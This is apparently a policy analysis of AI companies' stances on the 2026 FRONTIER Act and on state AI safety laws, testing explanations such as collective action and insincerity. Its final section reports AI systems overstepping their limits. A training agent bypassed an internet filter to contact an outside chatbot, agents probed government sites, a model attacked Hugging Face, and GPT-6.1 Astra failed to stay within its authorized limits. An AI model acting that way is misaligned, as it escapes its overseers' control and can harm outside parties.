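Large states' laws already come close to setting common rules. Legislators estimate that California, New York and Illinois together make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to WTOP News, and none of the companies could easily give up that much of it. Neither these laws nor a federal one would cover a Chinese developer with no American business.

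If a state law also binds OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, Anthropic loses little ground to them by supporting it. Anthropic's support for state laws is therefore consistent with the collective action explanation, although it is often cited as evidence against it on the grounds that a company worried about its rivals should wait for Congress. The explanation has more trouble accounting for the other companies, which resisted a common rule even though they face the same race and would get the same protection from it.

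Companies that complain about a patchwork of state laws should at least support a uniform federal rule. Of the four that have complained, only OpenAI has asked for an enforceable one, and only since June 2026. Google's proposal has no stated penalties, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly objected even to a national regulator run by the industry, and xAI has proposed nothing.

None of the five companies is publicly known to have endorsed or opposed either version of the FRONTIER Act itself. Their positions on it should have settled the question, because the bill as introduced in July offered the industry a single set of federal duties that would override the main state laws. The following table lists the closest evidence of where they stand.

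| Company | July version, which overrides stricter state laws | November rewrite, which lets them survive |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Circulated its own draft in October, with weaker emergency powers | Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a floor |
| OpenAI | Praised many provisions of the sponsors' proposal before they introduced the bill | Its June blueprint asks Congress to override state laws on the same risks |
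| Google | No known position | No known position; CCIA wants one national standard |
| Meta | No known position; supported preemption in 2025 | No known position |
| xAI | No known position | No known position |

Trade groups said a little more. In June, the bill's sponsors had released a broader draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the draft also required licensed auditors to check large developers every six months, with full access to their records, staff and systems. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two large industry associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, among the draft's supporters. Some of the industry was therefore willing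 to accept audits twice as often as Illinois requires in exchange for the freeze on state laws. That fits the collective-action explanation, but it also fits a plan to take the freeze and weaken the audits later.

The July bill was better for the companies in one respect, because its override of state laws had no expiry date, which Americans for Responsible Innovation complained about. Even so, Broadband Breakfast reports that CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Representative Trahan's office quoted praising the bill.

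The companies' silence before the November rewrite is more informative than their silence since, because nobody outside the negotiations has seen the full text of the rewrite. In July they could have had the uniform rule they had been asking for. They may have been bargaining in private or expecting the bill to fail. But the bill also provided for licensed verifiers and a power to suspend models, and the simplest explanation for the lack of enthusiasm is that some of them disliked those provisions more than the patchwork.

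The companies' responses to the full text should show which motive each one has. A company held back only by its rivals should accept either version, because both bind everyone. One that mainly dislikes differences between state laws should support the July version and oppose the rewrite, which sets a floor and so lets those differences continue. One that dislikes heavy obligations should oppose both, probably while praising the idea of national leadership.

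### Whether companies prefer rules they already follow

If companies engage in motivated reasoning, they will find good arguments for rules that are easy for them to follow and serious flaws in burdensome ones. Much of the record fits this prediction. When Anthropic backed the Illinois law, Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told NBC News that the requirements mirrored what leading companies already did voluntarily. In August 2025, when OpenAI asked California to accept its signature on the EU's code instead of separate state compliance, Lehane wrote that the code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California" (PYMNTS).

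The same pattern shows up in Congress. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said in September that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The leading companies already largely practice disclosure and transparency.

This doesn't prove that self-interest shaped anyone's reasoning. A company that thinks safety reports are useful will probably publish them first and then ask lawmakers to require them of others. To tell self-interest from sincere belief, we need examples of rules that a company supports but does not already follow.

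Anthropic had already dropped its own promise to pause when Amodei asked in November for a law that would let authorities stop training. The collective action problem explains this well, but a preference for familiar rules does not explain it.

OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53 is a weaker example. The company was tightening its own controls that month and had paused internal Astra work that didn't meet them, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It may have been asking California to require controls it was already building.

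Motivated reasoning is hard to refute as an explanation because people can fit it to almost any record after the fact. They can say that a company supports one law to help its reputation and opposes another to save money. The explanation becomes testable only if an analyst first ranks possible rules by how much they would cost a company, then predicts that its support will fall as the cost rises.

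Anthropic's record partly contradicts that prediction. It supported disclosure, then audits, then frequent outside evaluations, then a power to stop training, each more expensive for it than the last. The October draft is an exception because it made the power to stop training much harder to use. OpenAI fits the prediction better. It resisted SB 1047, which was expensive, and later backed audits, though it also resisted SB 53, which was cheap. Meta resisted both cheap and expensive rules, so its positions don't vary enough to test the prediction.

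Changing objections are the other sign to look for. OpenAI's main argument against state safety bills was federal expertise in 2024, duplication of existing frameworks in 2025, and uniformity and delays to defensive models in 2026. Google first objected to burdens on developers and fragmented regulation, then to the lack of testing standards. The bills differed, so some change was natural. But if a company's reasons keep changing and none comes with a condition that legislators could meet, outsiders can't check whether the reasons matter.

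A record that counted strongly against motivated reasoning would therefore have three parts. The company would say in advance what would change its mind, that thing would happen, and the company would then back a rule that hurt it more than its competitors. Anthropic's record has the first two parts, at least roughly. Whether it has the third depends on emergency powers held by an administration that has already punished the company once, and Anthropic's October draft was weakest on those powers. OpenAI's record doesn't yet have the first part, since the company has set no condition for letting a federal agency block releases.

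### OpenAI's pauses and the charge of insincerity

In 2026 OpenAI gave up several weeks of training and a planned product. This suggests that people there believe their own warnings, because we wouldn't expect them to give up much over warnings they didn't believe.

On August 18 OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning (a stage of training that uses rewards) on its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. On September 20 an agent in another training run got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*,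 2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to the agents that had probed government sites.

About a week later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

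Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the delay cost. Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that the company's recurring revenue was nearly $70 billion a year. If the new model would have raised that by 10%, a hypothetical figure, each month of delay cost about $580 million in revenue. A loss that large would be a reason to doubt that the delay was a publicity stunt.

Commercial and legal reasons could also explain why OpenAI paused. GPT-6.1 Astra ignored its limits, which would have mattered to business customers even if they never think about extinction. On July 31, before OpenAI announced its first pause, Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) called for a congressional investigation of the Hugging Face attack. By September, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies, and a senator had opened an inquiry into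 OpenAI. Another attack under this scrutiny could have been ruinous. OpenAI also wasn't willing to delay everything, since it began releasing an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, between the two pauses.

These commercial and legal motives explain the shelved release very well. They explain the training pauses nearly as well, because an unreleased model had carried out the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI could be liable for what its agents did during training. But a company has to worry about lawsuits over runaway agents only if its agents can do real damage. These motives therefore count against the crudest version of the charge, that AI companies invent dangerous abilities to advertise weak products.

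Delaying a model for safety is not good evidence that OpenAI's leaders believe in catastrophic risk, because Meta plays down that risk and says it delayed Muse for safety too.

The pauses are also weak evidence of what laws OpenAI wants. It announced the first one on the same day that it wrote to Massachusetts opposing frequent outside evaluations. Both decisions make sense for a company that takes the danger seriously and trusts its own judgment more than other people's, but also for one that wants to show it can regulate itself. The insincerity explanation predicts that warnings will fade once legislators draft real obligations, but OpenAI called for mandatory national rules a few weeks later. The explanation also predicts that a company will prefer general calls for regulation to bills with demanding requirements, which fits the Massachusetts letters.

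The explanation fits Anthropic less well, since the company endorsed the Massachusetts clause and kept warning. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it also halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after its own models' breaches. Those pauses are open to the same objections as OpenAI's. A delay not forced by an accident would be better evidence. Anthropic's decision in November to postpone its next main training run comes closer, because it came after the company's shares had started trading and months after the breaches became public. Even then, federal investigators gave the company a reason to be careful.
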